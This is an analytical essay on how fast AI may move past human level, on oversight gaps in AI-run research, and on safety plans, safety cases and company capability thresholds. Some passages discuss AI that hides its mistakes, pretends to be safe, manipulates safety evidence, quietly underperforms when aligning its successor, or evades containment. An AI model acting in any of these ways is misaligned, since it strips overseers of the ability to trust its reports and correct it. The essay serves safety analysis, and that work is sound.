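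*I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) more directly disputes the link between automated AI research and superintelligence. AI can practise AI research inside a company, where it gets results from its own experiments. To outperform experts in every other field, it may need data that takes much longer to collect. METR studied only AI research, so its findings shouldn't persuade someone who already thought progress would stall for lack of such data. On this view, the near-human period could last for years even if AI takes over its own development in 2027.

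Tadepalli also suspects that Anthropic's researchers had more computing power for experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but that is a separate explanation. If experiment compute had doubled relative to its old trend, then under Cotra's formula, doubling the rate of software progress would take twice the labour instead of four times as much. AI would then have contributed much less than Cotra estimates, and further acceleration would depend more on buying chips.

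The blogger nostalgebraist offers another explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Each company sped up only once, and Anthropic may have just made the same change in training later. Epoch AI also found, in a study of several measures, that reasoning models seemed to have driven the faster progress.

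I think nostalgebraist's explanation is the most serious challenge to the new forecasts, because a single improvement in training wouldn't necessarily make the next one come sooner. It also fits METR's finding that the speed-up is smaller when the data include every developer. But it doesn't explain why METR, after seeing the redacted evidence, concluded that most of the current acceleration came from AI. The next year of data should help settle this, because progress should stay steady at the new rate if nostalgebraist is right and accelerate further if there is a strong feedback loop.

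Few of the numbers that determine the length of the near-human period come from direct measurement.

| Quantity | Where the estimate comes from |
|---|---|
| Recent benchmark progress at Anthropic | Measured, but sensitive to the choice of data and method |
| AI's share of the acceleration | METR's judgement, based largely on redacted evidence |
| AI's effect on researchers' productivity | Staff reports, or calculations from an assumed formula |
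| Ability needed to automate all coding | A measured trend extended to a guessed endpoint |
| Importance of experiments compared with labour | Assumed in Cotra's calculation |
| Whether taste will improve faster than ideas become harder to find | Mostly guessed, since no AI has yet replaced all human AI researchers |
| Speed of progress outside AI research | Mostly guessed |

More data could make the first few rows much more precise without much narrowing the range of possible takeoff speeds. Lifland's estimate of a 40% chance of more than three years predates METR's findings, and an estimate made today might well be lower. But the findings don't rule out a long period near human level, because they describe AI that still works with human researchers.

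### Tracking oversight as research speeds up

Researchers proposed in 2026 that AI companies measure the difference between how much oversight AI-run research needs and how much it gets. This would show whether people were keeping up, even if nobody knew how long AI would stay near human level.

The five engineers could estimate the gap for their own company. If the model makes 40 important changes a day and each needs half an hour of expert review, they need 20 hours of review a day. If the engineers have a combined 15 hours for it, the gap is five hours. When the model starts making 80 changes a day, the gap grows to 25 hours unless the company hires more reviewers or slows the model down.

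Better tools can also reduce the need for oversight. Programmers rarely check the output of a compiler, the program that turns their code into instructions for a computer, because compiler errors are rare. People might eventually trust AI-run research similarly in some tasks, but research is broader than a compiler's job, and an AI, unlike a compiler, could have a reason to hide its mistakes.

The proposal's supporters say some of these measurements could be commercially sensitive, and suggest that companies might share them only with auditors or key government officials. But a company may agree to this kind of access and later restrict it. Midway through METR's assessment at Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny, the company dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer.

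The oversight that research gets is also easier to measure than the oversight it needs. The engineers can count the hours they spend on review, but if they don't fully understand a change, they can only guess how many hours a proper check would take.

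## Safety plans, the margin each assumes, and how they allow for error

Developers have to choose precautions before anyone knows how long AI will stay near human ability or how far it will then surpass people. The main safety plans suit different margins between AI and human ability, and a plan that works well at one margin can fail completely at another.

| Plan | Margin it could withstand | What it relies on | What would defeat it |
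|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary security and resilience | Small, or large only in narrow tasks | Institutions have time to adapt | AI gains power faster than they do |
| Containing near-human AI | Small | Restrictions that developers can test | AI finds a way round them that nobody tested |
| Handing safety research to trusted AI | Large, reached in stages | The first AIs in charge are both honest and competent | They have a flaw that people can't detect |
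| Keeping each model close to the one before | Small at each step, large in total | Smooth progress, and companies willing to stop between steps | A sudden jump, or a flaw that passes from model to model |
| Not building superintelligence | None, because it prevents a large margin | Governments enforce a limit for as long as necessary | Someone breaks the limit, or AI below it is already dangerous enough |

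### From ordinary security to a ban

Narayanan and Kapoor, who think people can stop capable AI from gaining dangerous power, favour resilience. Society would prepare for AI-assisted attacks and accidents much as it prepares for others, for example by repairing software quickly and keeping backups. They expect there to be time for this because important institutions will adopt AI slowly. In passages that the AI Futures Project quotes in its reply, they describe about 50 cases where software was used to predict people's behaviour, for example to judge criminal or insurance risk. Most relied on decades-old statistical methods, and a major reason was safety. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because each round of testing on real roads had to stay safe.

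According to the reply, the boldest users set the pace of AI adoption, rather than the most careful. Hospitals may take years to buy an AI system, but in one study 76% of doctors were already using ChatGPT to help with clinical decisions. The project is most concerned about AI companies, governments and armies. An AI company can use its newest model immediately, so slow adoption elsewhere wouldn't delay an intelligence explosion inside the company.

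This is a strong objection to relying on resilience alone, but resilience is still useful. Fixing known flaws makes software harder to attack, whether the attacker is a person, a near-human AI or something more capable, so the five engineers should do it under any of the plans.

The second plan is to restrict and monitor near-human AI so that it can do useful work even if its aims are bad. The plan's advocates do not claim that it would work against vastly superhuman systems.

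That useful work could include safety research. In the third plan, people build AIs that are at least as trustworthy as they are and at least as good at this research, and those AIs then make their successors safe. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) call this bootstrapping in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which describes Google DeepMind's approach. They point out that containment can't replace trust here, because restrictions might stop a misaligned model from causing severe harm but wouldn't make it try its best to align the next model, and people would find it hard to tell whether it had tried.

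The evidence supports part of this plan. AI agents have already reduced faults that researchers can measure, but models were little better than chance at judging research proposals. People could therefore hand over work on well-understood faults to AI much sooner than decisions about which new dangers deserve attention.

The fourth plan, from *Superintelligence of the gaps*, is to keep the increase in ability from each model to the next small. It still needs a trusted model to supervise the next one, so it is more a way to make each handover of safety research easier than an alternative to handing it over.

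MIRI's plan is to halt AI development before superintelligence exists. This avoids having to estimate how well oversight works when AI is far more capable than people, but people would still have to decide where to stop. A limit that allowed hundreds of millions of copies of a near-human AI would leave Karnofsky's scenario possible. The limit would also have to last. If there were a 3% chance each year that someone broke it, the chance of at least one breach in 20 years would be about 46%. Even a temporary halt could still be valuable if researchers used the time to make one of the other plans work.

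In an October 2025 LessWrong post, Ryan Greenblatt sorted plans by how much time people are willing to set aside for safety work. In Plan A, a strong international agreement allows a slowdown of perhaps ten years. In Plan B, the US government helps its companies gain one to three years for safety work. In Plan C, the leading company uses its own lead of about two to nine months. In Plan D, the company is mostly unwilling to use its lead this way, and a small group of concerned employees does what it can.

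These differences in time matter whatever the margin. A safety team that needs six months for each attempt at a safeguard could make about 20 attempts under Plan A, two to six under Plan B and at most one under Plan C. Under Plan D, it would have to get useful results from work the company was doing anyway. A method that usually works on the third attempt would be a reasonable choice only under Plans A and B.

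### Four kinds of safety case

Whichever plan a company follows, it eventually has to decide whether a particular system is safe enough to use. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough. Six industries in Britain already use safety cases. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) sorted the possible arguments about AI into four kinds by imagining why a robber won't steal a diamond. The robber might be an infant, in jail or honest, or the head of the security service might vouch that the diamond is safe.

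| Kind of argument | Claim about the AI | Ability level at which it gives out |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | It couldn't cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting | Before AI can do half of a leading economy's cognitive work, measured by value |
| Control | It couldn't do so under the developer's restrictions | When it can make plans that testers can't anticipate |
| Trustworthiness | It could, but it wouldn't | For many versions, when people can no longer judge its work |
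| Deference | Credible AI advisers judge it safe | No fixed level, but the advisers must be competent and honest |

The simplest safety argument is inability, the claim that a model is not capable of causing a catastrophe. Testers train the model on tasks it would have to manage first, and show that it still fails. They can also measure a margin of safety with easier versions of each task. A model that fails even the easiest version is probably far from dangerous, while one that fails only the hardest might succeed after a modest improvement. Clymer and colleagues rate this argument as strong and practical but unsuitable for very capable systems, because an AI that could do half of all cognitive work would probably have some dangerous ability too.

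*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) also expected the first safety cases to rest on inability arguments and later ones to need other kinds of argument. The other three kinds had no well-established methods at the time. Developers will therefore start to depend on the least tested arguments just when the systems are capable enough for a mistake to be catastrophic.

The trustworthiness argument has to cover situations that the tests didn't. An AI might behave well only on work that people can check. One way to rule this out is to show that the model isn't pretending to be safe. Clymer and colleagues think this could work for moderately capable systems, but not if the model's real tasks are much harder to judge than its tests. Another way is to read the model's beliefs from its internal activity and check that it believes its actions are harmless. In principle that would work at any margin,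 as long as the model can't interfere with the investigation. As of 2024, however, nobody had shown that language models have beliefs that researchers could find this way.

Deference would let people rely on AI advisers when the evidence is too complicated for them. Suppose the company with five engineers asks an adviser whether a new model is safe, and the adviser bases its answer on thousands of pages of experiments. The engineers can test the adviser's expertise on questions with known answers, but they also need a trustworthiness argument about the adviser before they accept its answer about the new model. Deference therefore works at a vast margin only if trust in the adviser was justified at a smaller margin and stayed justified at every step as the margin grew.

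A safety case can also take account of failed attempts. Suppose a company will withdraw all its systems as soon as it catches one of them trying to cause a catastrophe. If each attempt succeeds with probability s and the company catches it with probability c, and attempts are independent, the chance that one succeeds before the company catches any is

s / (s + c).

If s is 1% and c is 49%, this is 2%. If a more capable AI raises s to 10% and lowers c to 40%, it rises to 20%. The true figure could be higher, because an AI that fails without getting caught may learn from the attempt. Clymer and colleagues suggest allowing for this by giving the AI some practice attempts before measuring its chance of success.

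The argument itself could also be wrong. Charles Haddon-Cave's review of the crash of a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, proposed replacing safety cases with "risk cases" that concentrate on what could fail. Clymer and colleagues would keep safety cases and add risk cases written by outside experts. The decision-maker would hear both sides, as in a trial. This would help correct a company's bias towards its own product, but it wouldn't reveal a danger that neither side could imagine.

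Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) combines several of these arguments. Its main claims include that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe and widespread misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from certain lesser forms of misalignment. These claims correspond roughly to inability, trustworthiness and control. The report also includes a review of the assessment written by Claude, the model family being assessed. This resembles deference, but under Anthropic's policy the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy make the final decision.

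### Google DeepMind's assumptions

Google DeepMind's plan is unusually explicit about the margin it covers. Shah and colleagues designed it for AI that at least matches the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, and they leave new risks from superintelligence to later work. But they assume that AI won't stop improving when it equals the best people. On that assumption, AI will eventually exceed the abilities the plan covers, and the researchers will have to extend the plan before then.

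They expect to have warning because they also assume approximate continuity, meaning that general ability will grow without large jumps if computing power and research effort grow gradually. Developers can then prepare for the next few steps and find mistaken assumptions as they go, without needing safeguards against every imaginable AI.

The assumption is that AI progress is continuous relative to inputs, not calendar time. If AI makes research ten times faster, a step that used to take a year may take about five weeks. The step will be no larger, but people will have a tenth of the time to respond. Shah and colleagues therefore expect AI eventually to do most of the intellectual work on safety as well. The advance notice that continuity gives is useful only if people, or AIs they can trust, work fast enough to act on it.

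The plan can tolerate some surprises, but Shah and colleagues list three conditions: a sudden improvement mustn't take a model from complete inability to reliable success, surprises mustn't happen too often, and they mustn't affect many abilities at once. They argue that such jumps are rare, both in the history of technology and in AI. Performance on a task almost never goes from chance to above 90% in one increase in scale. The less predictable progress is, the wider the safety margin must be, and if progress were completely unpredictable, no company could afford adequate protection.

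AISI's hardest cyberattack test fits the first condition poorly, because OpenAI's models went from failing every time to succeeding every time, though a setup error contributed to the jump. A jump in one ability doesn't refute continuity in general, but as Sotala argued, one crucial ability could be enough for a catastrophe. A developer who relied on smooth average progress could be unprepared for a jump in that ability. Anthropic lists possible sudden change with scale as a limitation of its own assessment.

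### The expected risk of a plan

Nobody knows which margin a plan will face, so judging the plan only at the most likely margin is misleading. A calculation with invented numbers shows why.

| Margin | Chance of facing it | Chance that the plan fails there | Contribution to total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 60% | 5% | 3.0 percentage points |
| Medium | 30% | 40% | 12.0 percentage points |
| Vast | 10% | 95% | 9.5 percentage points |

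The total risk is 24.5%. The vast margin is the least likely case, but it contributes 9.5 percentage points, nearly two fifths of the total. Someone who planned only for the small margin would report a risk of 5%, about a fifth of the total.

Suppose that a more cautious plan fails 15% of the time at a small margin, 25% at a medium one and 60% at a vast one. Its total risk is 9 + 7.5 + 6 = 22.5%, which makes it the better plan even though it is three times as likely as the other to fail at a small margin, the most likely case. But the choice depends on how likely each margin is. If the chance of a medium margin stays at 30%, the cautious plan is better only when the chance of a vast margin is above about 5.6%. Two people who agreed about how well each plan works could therefore choose differently if one thought a vast margin was 3% likely and the other thought 10%.

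Better information could reduce the risk more than a better plan could. If developers following the first plan could recognise a vast margin in time to stop safely 80% of the time, the contribution from that case would fall from 9.5 points to 1.9, and the total risk from 24.5% to 16.9%. This assumes that the company would actually stop when warned.

### Thresholds, buffers and the time between tests

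AI companies try to get this kind of warning from capability thresholds, levels of ability at which their policies call for stronger safeguards. A threshold needs a baseline, which would keep rising if a company compared its newest model with people who already use AI. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) avoids this in one of its weapons thresholds by using a fixed baseline, a world with only the best AI of 2023. The test is whether a well-funded team could use the model in place of a world-leading specialist whom the team would need in that world.

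For AI research, a company can meet the policy's threshold by either of two tests. The first is whether its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. The second is whether the company observes or expects progress at twice the rate it would see without much help from AI. For this test, AI must plausibly account for much of the increase, and the faster progress must seem likely to lead to further acceleration. The first test compares AI with an organisation and requires no margin over it. The second measures AI's effect on the pace of research, so a model could meet it while still much worse than people at parts of the work.

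The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also gives two ways to reach its highest threshold for self-improvement. The leading indicator is a superhuman research agent. The lagging indicator is making an improvement equal to a generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeping up that pace for several months. By the time the lagging indicator is met, the company would already have built several generations in less than a year.

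Google DeepMind's framework links each threshold to a score on tests of dangerous abilities. According to Shah and colleagues, the company can forecast when a model will reach a threshold and prepare safeguards in time. All three companies have some way to act before the danger is fully present, but each depends on a forecast or on a test that stays informative as models improve.

A buffer is a simpler protection. A company that is unsure exactly where the danger begins can act while its models are still some distance away. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, called for a sixfold buffer in scale between its current models and a threshold. A year later the company dropped the number. Anthropic (2026) explains that some of its tests hadn't been designed to establish the buffer, and that it couldn't confidently predict such distances with its techniques. It relied on rough estimates instead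 and thought the risk was minimal while ability rose smoothly, but it warned that precise predictions might become necessary later.

Anthropic also lengthened the time between full rounds of testing from three months to six, because frequent testing left teams less time to test well. A fourfold increase in effective compute could trigger a new round earlier. The company's present policy requires a risk report every three to six months, and sooner for some models. For example, the company must publish an analysis within 30 days of deciding that a model it uses internally poses significantly more risk than those it has already covered.

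Faster progress makes a fixed buffer or interval less useful. In an example from Anthropic, effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year. If progress were twice as fast, it would grow 81-fold, because two years of growth would fit into one.

| Allowance | Growth of 9 times a year | Growth of 81 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| Time to grow fourfold, the earlier trigger for new tests | 7.6 months | 3.8 months |
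| Time to grow sixfold, the earlier buffer | 9.8 months | 4.9 months |
| Growth during two years of preparation | 81 times | About 6,600 times |

The last row matters because many safeguards take that long to prepare. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025), based on a workshop with 20 participants from several countries, recommends four safeguards for AI that does AI research. Developers should understand how their systems are trained and tested, detect serious misuse of computing power, tell their governments about catastrophic risks, and protect their software from theft. The paper warns that most safety practices need more than two years of preparation.

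They therefore treat each threshold as the deadline for finishing this work rather than the signal to begin it. Their first deadline comes when a company would lose more by giving up its AI agents than by dismissing half its engineers and researchers. Even at the slower rate in the table, a sixfold buffer wouldn't give a company enough time to prepare from scratch. To have two years' warning, it would have to start preparing while its models still seemed far too weak to justify the expense.

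### Anthropic's threshold decision

Anthropic's research threshold became harder to apply in 2026. In February the company decided that Claude Opus 4.6 didn't cross the version then in force, but acknowledged that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and required more subjective judgement than it liked. Anthropic had already committed to writing reports on sabotage risk for all new models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, so it could meet part of the higher standard without first settling whether a model had crossed the threshold.

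The company then clarified the threshold twice. In April it specified that AI must double the rate of progress, not just researchers' productivity, since doubling productivity might speed up progress much less. In July it excluded the case in which AI makes research much faster but the overall rate of progress stays constant because other sources of progress have slowed. It conceded that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize".

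On 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated in a filing for its planned sale of shares that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that an earlier version of the filing had said only that this might happen imminently. The company based its decision on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models", not on what it had seen current models do. A day earlier, it had stated in its report on Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model didn't meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner notes that the two statements can both be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is going.

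METR's evidence had pointed in the same direction. Its assessment, published five days before the filing, estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold, which METR called an early warning. If they had, the warning came nearly four months late, even under a rule that allowed the company to act on expectations.

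A rule based on observation alone would probably have been slower still. Suppose a company needs six months of results to confirm that progress has doubled. By then, it has made as much progress as it used to make in a year. Acting on a forecast avoids some of this delay but causes more false alarms. If unnecessary precautions would cost a company $10 million and late ones $200 million, it should act once the chance that it needs them exceeds 5%. A catastrophe would do far more than $200 million in damage, so a company that waits until it is almost certain will probably act too late.

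But a forecast is harder for outsiders to check than a measurement, and a company under pressure could choose a reassuring forecast. Anthropic's forecast led it to acknowledge more risk, which makes this decision more credible, but its next forecast could still be too optimistic.

The decision also doesn't require Anthropic to stop. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the original policy committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of ability. The company replaced this commitment in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw little sense in making promises alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic adds that if careful developers paused, the least careful ones could set the pace.

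At the research threshold, the policy instead lists security projects, complete records of important AI development work, systematic tests of the models' behaviour, and risk reports with outside review. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company had already finished one item on the list, an automated system meant to find weaknesses in its safeguards at least as well as all the participants in its public reward programme combined. It completed the system on 6 October, almost three months early.

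The policy recommends much more for the whole industry. Each developer should make a strong argument that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own, and should consider that the AIs might have manipulated the evidence. Anthropic promises to delay development to make this argument only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a similarly capable model. It also promises to delay, if necessary, to match its competitors' safeguards, but only if every competitor that has such a model, or is about to, can show that the risk is contained. Neither promise would apply if a close competitor were careless. Anthropic could still choose to pause, but its policy would require the least of it in the most dangerous kind of race.

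Anthropic has a real reason for this, since a single company can't secure the time that Greenblatt's Plans A and B assume. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for coordination to slow the most advanced AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that the size of the risk depends on how people build and govern AI, and he proposes principles for legislation. Until governments adopt similar principles, crossing the threshold mainly changes what the company must prepare and disclose.

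### Outside assessors

Outside assessors can correct for a company's interest in a favourable verdict. Anthropic's policy requires at least one outside assessor to review a risk report if it covers a model that crosses the research threshold and the public version omits important information. The reviewer can't have a financial stake in Anthropic. It receives a nearly unredacted report and may publish its disagreements, but not confidential details. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, approves the reviewer and can request a review at other times.

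It is less clear whether the November decision triggers this requirement, because the rule applies to a report on a model that crosses the threshold. The company announced that its overall progress had crossed the threshold but that its newest released model had not. A trigger based on expectations works best if its duties also start when the expectation is formed.

*Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes Anthropic's plan to give evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams, which goes further than having them review finished reports. The evaluators would check safety practices, report incidents and track three measures: how much AI research AI itself does, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Regular measurements could reveal a change in the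 pace of AI development between reports.

Assessors still depend on what the company lets them publish. In its October assessment, METR at least kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed information and to say whether its findings depended on the removed information.

Independent assessors can notice that a company has ignored a bad result or stretched a definition, but if a model's work is beyond everyone's understanding, they will miss the same flaws as the company's own staff. Review also takes time. The policy asks for comments within 30 days. In that time, a company progressing twice as fast as before would make what used to be two months' progress. The policy also doesn't yet require reviewers to finish before the board considers the report.
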